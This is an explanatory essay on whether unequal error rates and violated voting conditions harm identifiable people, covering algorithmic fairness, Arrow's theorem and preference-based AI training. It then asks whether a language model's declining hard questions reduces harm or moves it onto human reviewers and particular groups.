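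## Is a broken fairness or voting condition a harm to anyone?

Amsterdam stopped Smart Check partly because the system's mistakes fell unequally on different groups. Stopping it for that reason assumes that unequal error rates wrong somebody, which the fairness theorem doesn't establish. Philosophers disagree about which fairness conditions matter, and voting theorists face the same question about the conditions in Arrow's theorem.

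### Hedden's coins

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) looks for a predictor that is obviously fair but still breaks the usual conditions. One such case would show that any condition it breaks isn't necessary for fairness.

Suppose each person receives a coin at random. The coins are weighted differently, and each has a label giving its true chance of landing heads. Each person is then assigned at random to one of two rooms, and the task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The method expected to predict best uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads whenever the score is above 0.5, regardless of which room the person is in.

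In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 people have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. Suppose the coins land heads at exactly the labelled rates. In room A, 9 of the first 12 people and 1 of the other 8 get heads. In room B, 6 of the first 10 and 4 of the other 10 get heads.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Share who get heads | 50% | 50% |
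| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Heads predictions that are right | 75% | 60% |
| Tails predictions that are right | 87.5% | 60% |
| Wrong predictions overall | 20% | 40% |
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

Of the eleven proposed conditions Hedden checks, only calibration within groups holds, because a label of 0.6 means a 60% chance in either room. The other ten fail because the labels in room B are closer to 0.5, which makes those coins harder to predict. The fairness theorem doesn't force any of these failures, since the base rates are equal.

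It is hard to find anyone in room B with grounds to complain about the unequal error rates. To give room A the same error rates as room B, the predictor would have to ignore some labels and make four more mistakes in room A, and nobody in room B would benefit.

Hedden doesn't claim that the example resembles COMPAS. Race, unlike a room, affects how people live and what their records contain. He accepts that a broken condition can be evidence of unfairness. He argues only briefly for calibration, saying that without it the same score would correspond to different risks in different groups. He concludes that no statistical condition is necessary for fairness "except perhaps" calibration.

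Hedden also separates the fairness of a predictor from the effects of using it. A congestion charge may burden poorer drivers, but a city could keep the charge and cut their income tax. He thinks there is sometimes good reason to modify or abandon a fair algorithm when it unavoidably harms a disadvantaged group and no such remedy is feasible. So even if he is right about fairness, an organisation still has to consider whom the algorithm would harm.

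### What unequal errors can reveal

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman defends a measure other than calibration. She argues that calibration concerns what to believe about someone with a given score, while fairness is usually about how to treat that person.

Anyone who acts on an uncertain prediction has to weigh false positives against false negatives. Airport staff search many harmless travellers because missing one terrorist could be deadly. Criminal courts give more weight to avoiding false positives, following William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a court required proof beyond reasonable doubt for white defendants but only a probability above one half for Black defendants, it would be treating them unequally. Hellman argues that a court does the same thing if it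 accepts a different balance of false positives and false negatives for each group. She therefore compares the ratio of the two error rates between groups.

She acknowledges that the overall ratio can mislead, because it includes people who are far from the cut-off. In Hedden's example, the false positive rate is three times the false negative rate in room A but equal to it in room B. Yet the predictor uses the same cut-off in both rooms, so the two kinds of mistake carry the same relative weight in each.

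Hellman concludes that unequal ratios give a decision-maker reason to investigate, especially when one group has suffered discrimination, but don't prove unfairness. The data may be wrong, for example because police arrest one group more readily. Or the data may be accurate but reflect an earlier injustice, and using it can then lead to what Hellman calls compounding injustice. For example, if Black children had to attend worse schools and left early, anyone relying on a tool that counts little education as a sign of risk would treat them worse again because of that injustice.

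Another of her examples shows how equally reliable results can conceal large differences in what happens to people. A hundred women and a hundred men take an exam:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared, graded A | 60 | 16 |
| Prepared, graded C | 6 | 22 |
| Unprepared, graded A | 20 | 5 |
| Unprepared, graded C | 14 | 57 |

An A correctly indicates that a student is prepared about 75% of the time for both sexes, and a C correctly indicates that a student is unprepared a little over 70% of the time. But 22 of the prepared men (58%) get a C, compared with 9% of the prepared women. Those men can say exactly what they lost, which is an A that a better exam might have given them.

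Hellman imagines that the low grades help other men, who were unprepared and never took the exam, because they now face less competition for jobs. She thinks this does nothing to make the exam fair to the men who took it. She is answering the legal scholar Aziz Huq, who would judge a criminal justice tool by its total effect on a minority group, including crime victims. Hellman is right that one person's gain doesn't cancel another person's unfair treatment. But deploying a tool also affects crime victims, so an organisation should count their gains without using them to hide the losses of the people it scores.

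The prepared men might have two separate complaints. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes complaints about being treated worse than other people from complaints about being treated worse than one should be. Giving more prepared women a C would resolve the first complaint without helping any of the men.

### Are people like coins?

In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) object that Hedden's predictor uses information about each person's own coin. A court can't release a defendant a thousand times to see how often they reoffend, so tools such as COMPAS rely on the records of other people.

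Viganò and colleagues compare two ways of pricing car insurance. One uses only the customer's own driving record, and the other uses the accidents of people of the same age and sex. Many people object to the second because it makes them pay for what others did. Viganò and colleagues treat this as a moral reason against such predictions that other reasons can outweigh, as when a doctor in an emergency uses group statistics to save a patient's life. They suggest that predictions from other people's data may be fair only if the harm from mistakes is proportionate across groups, and that equal error rates might make it proportionate.

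Hedden partly answers this objection by repeating his argument with an ordinary prediction about reoffending and people assigned to rooms at random. But he still assumes that each score is the individual's true probability, which a tool trained on other people's records can't guarantee. The objection therefore limits what his coin example shows. It doesn't establish that equal error rates are necessary, and Viganò and colleagues say only that they may be. Equal error rates also wouldn't remove the original complaint, since the insurer would still judge its customers by how other people drive.

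Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that calibration can't ensure a score means the same thing for everyone, because each person belongs to many groups. Suppose a tool gives 100 Black and 100 white defendants a score of 50%, and 50 in each group reoffend. The tool is calibrated by race at that score. But suppose also that in each group, 35 of the 50 defendants under 25 reoffend, compared with 15 of the 50 older ones. For an older defendant of either race, 30% would be a better estimate.

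Adding age to the tool would fix this example, but the same problem could reappear with another characteristic. Hu points out that no imperfect predictor is calibrated for every group, since one possible group is exactly the people it gets wrong. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, adds that people don't usually think a lack of calibration makes ordinary hiring unfairly biased, and asks why algorithms should be judged differently.

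Weakening calibration may not remove the conflict either. One alternative, base rate tracking, requires only that the difference between two groups' average scores match the difference between their base rates. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) prove in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* that this condition is also incompatible with equal error rates except in trivial cases.

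For a deployment decision, it may be more useful to ask how a broken condition affects people's welfare. *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (Patty and Penn, 2023) shows that statistical and welfare-based notions of fairness are disconnected in theory, but that in certain circumstances equal error rates amount to "envy freeness", which broadly means that nobody would rather have someone else's treatment. Unequal error rates can therefore indicate something people have reason to mind in one setting but not in another.

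### Arrow's theorem

Voting conditions raise the same difficulty. In its usual modern form, Arrow's theorem concerns a group that must combine its members' rankings of three or more options. It requires that:

- the method works whatever rankings the members hold;
- the result is itself a consistent ranking, so if the group puts A above B and B above C, it also puts A above C;
- if everyone prefers A to B, so does the group;
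- the group's order of A and B depends only on how each member orders those two, and not on where anyone puts C (the independence of irrelevant alternatives);
- there is no dictator, meaning a member whose preferences the group's ranking always follows.

No method meets all of these conditions. Most real voting methods violate the independence condition, and whether that harms anyone depends on facts that the rankings don't contain.

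In a Borda count with three options, each voter gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their last. Suppose three of five voters rank the options A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. B wins with 7 points to A's 6. If C drops out and the voters score only A and B, A wins by three first places to two, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

Now suppose each option is worth something between 0 and 1 to each person. If the three people who prefer A value it at 1 and B at 0.9, while the other two value B at 1 and A at 0, then B is worth 4.7 in total and A only 3. The Borda count has broken Arrow's condition and chosen B, the better option. But if the three value A at 1 and B at 0.1, while the other two value B at 1 and A at 0.8, then A is worth 4.6 and B only 2.3. The Borda count still chooses B, and the group gets half the value it would have had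 from A. The rankings are identical in both cases, so no method that uses only rankings can distinguish them.

### A majority against every option

Arrow's requirement of a consistent ranking rules out simple majority voting because of cases like this one, with three groups of equal size:

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | A | B | C |
| Group 2 | B | C | A |
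| Group 3 | C | A | B |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A. So whichever option the groups choose, two-thirds of the people would rather have one particular alternative.

This failure may be less serious than it sounds. If the groups choose A, switching to C would move group 1 from its first choice to its last. If a first choice is worth 1 to everyone, a second choice 0.5 and a last choice 0, people would get an average of 0.5 under every option. A majority does prefer C to A, but an equally large majority would prefer another option to C. A random draw would at least give each group the same chance of its first choice.

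The answer changes if the groups don't need a common option. If they are choosing a film to watch at home, each group can watch its favourite, and the average rises to 1. Imposing a single film would then leave two-thirds of the people worse off for no reason. If they are choosing the route of a road, they have to share the result. The rankings are the same in both cases, but the loss from a single choice is avoidable only in the first.

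A cycle can also let a group gain by voting dishonestly. Suppose the groups vote on A against B, and then on the winner against C. If everyone votes honestly, A beats B and then loses to C, group 1's last choice. If group 1 instead votes for B in the first round, B wins both rounds, and group 1 gets its second choice. Group 3 falls from its first choice to its last.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that such opportunities are hard to eliminate. Their theorem covers methods that always pick a single winner, don't use chance, accept any rankings and allow at least three options to win. Every such method either has a dictator or sometimes lets a person get a better result by misreporting their preferences. The theorem doesn't show how often this happens. A successful dishonest vote can do traceable damage, as it did to group 3, but the mere possibility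 of one hurts nobody. An organisation would need to know whether its voters have the information and the motive to exploit such an opportunity.

### One model for many people

Developers of language models face a version of this problem when they train on people's preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers. The developer fits a "reward model" that predicts which answers people prefer, then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people disagree, this process has to combine their preferences somehow.

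Abhilash Mishra's 2023 paper *AI Alignment and Social Choice* applies Arrow's theorem and related results to RLHF. Mishra concludes that there is no uniquely democratic way to align one model with everyone, and that any attempt will override some preferences that individuals regard as private. He recommends that governments require developers to disclose how they combine feedback, and that developers align models more narrowly with particular groups of users.

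The film example supports the second recommendation, since separate models could give each group what it prefers. The recommendation works less well when the answer one person gets affects someone else. A group of users might want a model that helps them track down their former partners, whose preferences wouldn't have shaped the model. People within a group can also disagree, and Arrow's theorem applies to any group of two or more. Narrowing a model avoids this problem only if its users' preferences are similar enough that the method for combining them needn't handle every possible set of rankings.

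In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argue that the study of voting can help developers decide who should give feedback, what form it should take and how to combine it. Theorems about voting show which conditions conflict, so a developer can choose which to keep. The paper also discusses independence of clones, which means that adding near-copies of an option doesn't change the result. This could matter more for language models than for elections, because a model can easily produce twenty versions of the same answer.

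Their case is persuasive because developers who use RLHF are using a voting method, even if they ignore voting theory. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) explain in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that RLHF picks the Borda winner if nothing limits how far training can move the model. Those developers have therefore adopted a rule with known strengths and weaknesses, whether or not they meant to.

### When the options contain different people

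Peter Eckersley's 2019 paper *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* draws on population ethics, which compares outcomes containing different numbers of people. A well-known puzzle from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows why such comparisons are difficult. It begins with a million people whose welfare is 100 each. Adding another million whose welfare is only 10 each, but whose lives are still worth living, doesn't seem to make things worse, because nobody is worse off. Giving all two million a welfare of 60 instead then seems better, because total welfare rises from 110 million to 120 million and everyone is equal. Repeating these steps eventually leads to an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living, which most people think is worse than the original million.

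At least one of the three judgements must be wrong, but each is hard to give up. Philosophers have turned puzzles like this into formal impossibility theorems. Eckersley concludes that systems that make high-stakes decisions about human lives, such as medical software or autonomous weapons, shouldn't maximise a single fixed objective. He suggests giving them uncertain objectives, which might leave some outcomes unranked or spread probability across several complete rankings.

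The theorems then set a minimum amount of uncertainty. In Parfit's puzzle, every consistent ranking breaks at least one of the three judgements. If a system spreads its probability across such rankings, the probabilities of breaking the three judgements add up to at least 1, so at least one is a third or more. The system could refer a decision to a person when its rankings disagree, but that person faces the same puzzle, and the system still needs a rule for when nobody is available.

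It is also hard to say who loses when one of these conditions fails, because some of the people exist in only one of the outcomes. But most deployment decisions mainly affect people who will exist either way, and researchers can at least try to measure the loss to them.

### Measuring the loss

Gölz and colleagues do this for training on preferences. They suppose that each possible answer has a utility between 0 and 1 for each user. They define a training method's distortion as the highest average utility any permitted model could give users, divided by the average utility the method's model gives them. They take the worst case of this ratio over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost, and a distortion of 2 means users could get as little as half of what was possible.

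Users don't report these utilities, but only choose between two answers. The chance that a user picks answer x over answer y is 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is the user's utility for x minus their utility for y. The number β measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

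when there are many possible answers, however many users take part. If people would choose a worthless answer over a perfect one 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and the minimum is about 2.34. In the worst case, users get about 43% of the average utility that was possible.

The proof uses a population whose choices don't reveal what it wants. Suppose there are 1,000 users with this value of β. For 187 of them, one special answer has a utility of 1 and every other answer has a utility of 0. For the other 813, the special answer has a utility of 0 and every other answer has a utility of 0.1. When users compare the special answer with another one, the 187 choose it 99% of the time and the 813 choose it about 39% of the time, so it wins half its comparisons overall. Every other answer also wins half, so a developer who sees only these results can't do better than guess. The special answer has an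 average utility of 0.187, while each of the others has an average of about 0.081.

The 187 people lose the most, and nothing in the data shows that they exist. Their loss may still be avoidable. If each user made several comparisons, a developer could notice that some people choose the special answer every time. The minimum would then no longer apply to every method, though it would still apply to many standard ones, including RLHF.

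Some training methods also do worse than the minimum. Training usually has to keep a model close to its starting version, and the limits depend on whether that restriction applies:

| Method | Worst-case distortion without the restriction | Worst-case distortion with it |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Between about β and a multiple of β² | Can grow exponentially with β, or without any limit |
| Nash learning from human feedback | About β/2 | About β/2 |
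| Any method, one comparison per user | At least about β/2 | At least about β/2 |

The first row also covers direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that skips the separate reward model. Nash learning looks for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture would beat in an average comparison, rather than giving each answer a single reward. In the three-group cycle, it would choose each option a third of the time. Nash learning's worst-case distortion equals the minimum.

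RLHF can go badly wrong when most comparisons involve an answer that the restricted model can hardly ever give. The reward model then becomes more accurate about that answer and less accurate about the ones the restricted model can use. Among those, it may score an answer that a tiny minority loves higher than one that a large majority mildly likes.

These results identify a loss that a developer might avoid by changing methods, but they don't show that today's users suffer it. They describe worst cases, and the exponential result relies on a large mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the starting model gives. Gölz and colleagues don't know how badly RLHF can do when the two match. Buyers who choose a model from a leaderboard such as Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by a similar method, face the same uncertainty. The top model could in theory be much less useful to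 the average user than one ranked below it.

### Which groups lose

Average utility can also rise while some groups do worse. A chatbot with user accounts can give different people different answers, and Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) use this in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. Their method, GLHF, keeps a separate mixture of answers for each group the developer names in advance. Someone who belongs to several groups gets a blend of those groups' mixtures.

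With enough data, every named group provably gets the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population. If nearly all of a group's members share a favourite answer that the model is allowed to give, the group's distortion approaches 1.

They tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, looking at everyone together and at five groups defined by characteristics such as age, coffee expertise and having children. The learning methods saw only one simulated comparison per person. The researchers then used the ratings of people left out of training to calculate how well each group had done:

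| Method | Average distortion for the worst-off group |
|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 |
| Serving the four coffees equally often | 1.12 |
| GLHF without groups | 1.25 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 |

The two methods that learned one mixture for everybody raised average welfare compared with serving the coffees equally often, but lowered welfare for several groups. An organisation that looked only at the average would have counted this as an improvement. These losses were avoidable, because serving groups differently reduced distortion for every group in the study.

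Little is at stake in a cup of coffee, and the researchers picked the groups after looking at a sample of the ratings. They found a similar improvement, from 1.36 with Nash learning to 1.07, when a language model rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing sixteen different people. Two of those answers were false, and people can rate a false answer highly, so giving a group what it prefers won't always benefit that group.

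GLHF also protects only the groups that a developer has named, and its accuracy for each group depends on how many members take part. Reaching the same accuracy for a group that makes up 1% of users as for the whole population would take roughly 100 times as many participants overall, so small minorities would be the last to benefit.

### When a failed condition counts against deployment

A failed condition is a reason against deployment when someone can trace it to losses for identifiable people, and another option would avoid those losses. A description is enough to identify them, as with the prepared men who get a C or the groups that Nash learning served worse than an equal mix of coffees. The people in Hedden's room B don't meet this test, because no other predictor would help them. Neither does a majority that dislikes a road's route when every other route would have an equally large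 majority against it.

The other option might be a different model, a different way of collecting data, the existing process or no system at all. It may harm other people, and an organisation has to count them too. In the voting cycle, switching from A to C helps groups 2 and 3 but leaves group 1 worse off.

People can lose something even when the results are no worse. If one person's preferences settled every question, the others could reasonably object even if that person chose well, because they would have no say. People may also care about being judged on their own record, as Viganò and colleagues argue. These losses can count under the same test, since other people can identify who suffers them and what would prevent them. However, no measure of distortion includes them.

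By this test, Smart Check's unequal errors were a weak reason for Amsterdam to stop, because returning to caseworkers with a similar bias may not have reduced the harm to women. The extra needless investigations the model caused were a better reason, because the existing process would probably have avoided them.

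## Does declining hard cases reduce harm or move it?

A false statement from a language model can hurt whoever relies on it. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, mention lawyers who paid a $5,000 fine for submitting court cases that did not exist. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations and have proved that some models must produce them. A model can avoid a falsehood by declining to answer, but the person who asked must then find the answer elsewhere or go without.

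### Why a calibrated model produces falsehoods

Kalai and Vempala's theorem concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. Suppose a training text contains 100 posts about lunches, in which 20 facts appear three times each and another 40 appear once. A post picked at random has a 40% chance of containing a fact that appears nowhere else in the text. The next post from the same source should therefore have about a 40% chance of containing a new fact. This is the Good–Turing estimate, and it doesn't require knowing what the missing facts are.

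The first stage of training pushes a model to match how often things appear in real text. Posts from the training text make up only about 60% of what people will write next, so a calibrated model gives about 40% of its probability to new posts. But nothing in the training text shows which new posts are true. If only 1 in 1,000 plausible new posts is true, nearly all of that 40% goes to false ones, so about 40% of the posts the model writes will be false. A model that only repeated its training posts would make no mistakes, but it would be miscalibrated because it would never write new ones.

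In general, the hallucination rate is at least the share of facts that appear only once in the training text, minus the model's miscalibration and two further terms. Those terms are small when the training text is large and false statements vastly outnumber true ones. The bound holds for any model design, even if the training text contains no errors, but it assumes that unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026) adds that without a further assumption about how probability is spread over unseen facts, the bound weakens as the training text grows, until it no longer excludes any hallucination rate.

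The theorem covers fewer mistakes than the paper's title suggests. It does not explain why a model would get arithmetic wrong, or facts that appear many times in the training data. Published articles usually appear there several times, in CVs and indexes for example, so invented references need another explanation. Looking references up in a database could prevent many of these errors. Kalai and Vempala add that later training can reduce hallucination, but it leaves the model somewhat less calibrated.

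### Generating and checking

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues extend the theorem to models that receive questions and can answer "I don't know". They do this by linking generating statements to the simpler task of classifying them as valid or not.

Half the statements in their imagined classification test are valid ones drawn from real text, and half are falsehoods picked at random. To use a language model as the classifier, they accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible falsehoods. They prove that

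error rate when generating ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements and δ measures miscalibration at that cut-off.

Suppose a model has to give the birthday of someone who isn't in its training text, and it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. One date is true and 364 are false, so the cut-off is 1/364. Every date has a probability of 1/365, which is below the cut-off, so the classifier rejects them all. The classifier is right about the false dates but wrong about the true one, which makes up half the test, so its misclassification rate is 50%. Since no date is above the cut-off, δ is 0. The formula gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

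The factor of 2 comes from the design of the test. A falsehood that the classifier wrongly accepts counts for 1/(2E) of the test, but the model generates it with probability above 1/E. When the classifier wrongly rejects valid statements, a calibrated model still has to spread about the same total probability over the rejected statements, nearly all of which are false.

Classifiers also fail because they are badly suited to a task. Better engineering can fix these errors, so they are not part of the harm floor. When Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. Language models process text in chunks instead of letters, which makes counting letters awkward. DeepSeek-R1, which works through problems step by step, spelled the word out and got the right answer.

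### Why tests reward guessing

Later training could teach a model to decline when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have too little incentive to do this, because most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for declining.

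Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, measured the effect on four leading models with 4,326 factual questions. They used a simple safeguard: the model answers each question twice, checks whether the answers agree, and declines if they don't. The percentages below follow from the scores they report with and without a penalty for errors:

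| Model | Right, before → after | Wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The safeguard removed between a third and two-thirds of the errors, yet it would lower each model's place in a ranking based on accuracy. This is good evidence that such rankings discourage caution. It doesn't show how much of today's error rate the rankings cause, since developers also have customers who complain about falsehoods.

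### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) proves the much broader result that no language model can match every set of correct answers a computer could calculate.

A common way to prove such limits is to list all possible models and all possible questions, then define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on. Each model on the list is then wrong at least once. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) acknowledges that this argument needs a set of correct answers defined from outside the list of models. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a stronger version, in which a single set of correct answers makes every model wrong on infinitely many questions.

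These proofs don't depend on how anyone builds or trains the model. But they reveal little about harm, because they don't show how often people ask the questions that models get wrong. A model that failed only on questions more than a million words long would fail on infinitely many questions, but might never mislead anyone.

In these proofs, "I don't know" also counts as a failure unless it is the correct answer. If it were always acceptable, the proofs would also not apply to a model that always gave it. Kalai and colleagues describe a slightly more useful exception, a system that uses a calculator and a database of fixed questions, and says "I don't know" to everything else. Xu and colleagues' conclusion is about models used as "general problem solvers", which that system is not. These theorems rule out a model that answers every question correctly, but an organisation can still have one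 that states very few falsehoods if it accepts fewer answers.

### When a system should decline

In a 1970 paper on pattern recognition, C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for when to decline. Suppose a wrong answer costs e, declining costs d, and a correct answer costs nothing. If the system's best answer has a probability p of being right, giving it costs (1 − p) × e on average. The system should therefore answer only when p is greater than 1 − d/e. If misreading a scan costs £1,000 on average and a second reader costs £50, the system should answer only when it is more than 95% likely to be right.

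A test can build in the same rule. To make it worth answering only above a confidence of t, the test gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −t/(1 − t) for an error. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. An answer that is 75% likely to be right then has an expected score of 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, the same as declining. At 80% the expected score is 0.2, and at 70% it is −0.2. (Kalai and colleagues' 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, which would put the break-even point at 67%. The 2026 paper gives 3.)

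The 2026 paper also tested whether models adjust when the question states the scoring. The four models declined more often as the penalty for errors rose, but not often enough. With scoring equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so declining every question would have scored higher.

Chow's rule works only if the system's confidence is accurate. Kalai and Vempala point out that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam before its later training and less so afterwards. So the training that makes a model more cautious can also make its confidence a worse guide to when it should decline. An organisation has to check the system's calibration on its own questions, for instance by testing whether about 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are right.

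### How often current models decline

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test released in October 2026, asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Two of the leading models reach similar net scores in very different ways:

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
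| Right | 68% | 59% |
| Wrong | 22% | 5% |
| Declined or partly answered | 10% | 37% |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |
| Score if an error costs 3 points | 2 | 45 |

(Some columns don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

Fable 5.1 is the better choice for someone who can check answers easily and wants as many right ones as possible. Gemini 4 Carbon is better when the penalty for an error is more than about half the value of a correct answer. The last row applies a penalty that the test didn't use, and either model might behave differently if its instructions mentioned a penalty.

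Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest, at 4%. A buyer shouldn't rely on this figure alone, because a model that declined every question would score 0%.

Models have improved quickly on this measure. When the test launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* reported a best net score of 4.8, with only three models above zero. The top score is now 54, even though the current version leaves out questions that had become too easy. The high error rates in 2025 were therefore not a mathematical minimum, although net scores rose because models both knew more and judged better when to decline.

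General tests may not predict how a model behaves in a particular job. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) cites research in which medical models that diagnosed well weren't necessarily good at abstaining, and models often answered even when explicitly given the option to decline. It also points out that earlier work doesn't distinguish between the possible next steps. A patient with unclear symptoms may need another question or a blood test, and handing the case to a doctor straight away may not help.

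### What happens to the declined cases

Suppose a system receives 1,000 questions. It is 95% accurate on 800 of them and 60% accurate on the other 200. If it answers them all, it makes 40 errors on the first group and 80 on the second, or 120 in total. If it declines the 200 hard questions, it makes 40 errors.

If nobody else answers those 200 questions, people avoid 80 wrong answers but lose 120 correct ones. Declining is then worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. This matches Chow's rule, since t/(1 − t) is 1.5 when t is 60%.

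If people answer the 200 questions instead, the total depends on how often they are wrong:

| Who answers the 200 hard questions | Errors on those 200 | Errors on all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The system | 80 | 120 |
| People who are wrong 20% of the time | 40 | 80 |
| People who are wrong 40% of the time | 80 | 120 |
| People who are wrong 50% of the time | 100 | 140 |

Deferral therefore reduces errors only if people are wrong on fewer than 40% of these questions. Their average accuracy can be misleading. Suppose people working alone would make 150 errors on the full 1,000 questions, an error rate of 15%, but 100 of those errors would be on the 200 hard questions, a rate of 50%. Deferring the hard questions to them would give 140 errors in total, which is fewer than people would make alone but more than the system would make alone.

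The second decision-maker can also be another model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refuses some science questions for safety reasons, not because it is uncertain. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that it scored 93.18% on a test of graduate-level science when an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the questions it had refused. When the testers counted refusals as failures, it scored 55.56%, so more than a third of the test's marks depended on what happened to the refused questions.

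### How people handle deferred cases

Researchers usually estimate the benefit of deferral by combining a system's past answers with people's past answers. This assumes that people who know a system has declined a case will handle it as they would without the system. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine American states.

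Each clinician read nine of 45 cases of acute respiratory failure, all based on real patients, and decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. A patient could have any combination of the three. The clinicians handled the first three cases alone. For the other six, an AI model gave a score for each condition. Some clinicians saw every score, while others saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of scores likely to mislead them.

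The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to choose which scores to withhold, so about 89% of the withheld scores were wrong. No real system could pick out its own mistakes so well. For those conditions, the clinicians did as follows:

| | No AI | AI score shown | AI deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
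| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Deferring was better than showing misleading scores, mainly because it prevented unneeded treatments. But clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did without AI, and the increase was statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues note that for these patients a missed treatment may be more harmful than an unneeded one. Accuracy also fell from 62% to 55%, though that drop wasn't statistically significant.

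Clinicians may have taken the deferral as a hint that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean that. They may also have focused on the conditions that had a visible score. The rate of missed treatments was 13 percentage points higher than without AI among clinicians who had never used such a tool at work, but only 2 points higher among those who had. This suggests that training could help, but the experienced group also included more physicians and more older people. Clinicians also always saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness could explain some of the increase in missed treatments.

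A change of this size could reverse a decision to defer. If people made mistakes on 38% of the 200 hard questions in the earlier example, as these clinicians did without AI, deferral would lead to 116 errors in total, slightly fewer than the system's total. If they made mistakes on 45%, as these clinicians did when the AI deferred, there would be 130 errors, more than the system's total. An organisation that had tested its staff only without the system would wrongly choose to defer.

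Accuracy can also fall during the day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) cites a radiologist who made a critical mistake after reading 162 cases in one day, when a typical load was about 50. Its method accounts for people's workload and sends more cases to the AI when they are tired. The researchers tested it with simulated people, so hospitals would need to find out how quickly their own staff tire. An organisation that cuts staff because a system handles the easy cases could well overload those who remain, and they would see only hard cases.

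### Who gets an answer

Declining uncertain cases usually raises average accuracy, but it may help some groups much less than others. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied this on five datasets. In each, they looked at what happened to the group on which the model was least accurate as it declined more cases:

| Dataset | Size | Task | Accuracy for the worst-off group |
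|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 412,349 sentence pairs | Decide whether one sentence follows from another | Rose, but more slowly than for other groups |
| CelebA | 202,599 photographs | Identify hair colour | Fell |
| Waterbirds | 11,788 photographs | Tell waterbirds from landbirds | Sometimes rose, sometimes fell |
| CheXpert-device | 156,848 X-rays | Detect fluid around the lungs | Sometimes rose, sometimes fell |
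| CivilComments | 448,000 comments | Detect toxic comments | Sometimes rose, sometimes fell |

On MultiNLI, declining half of all cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst-off group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 percentage points.

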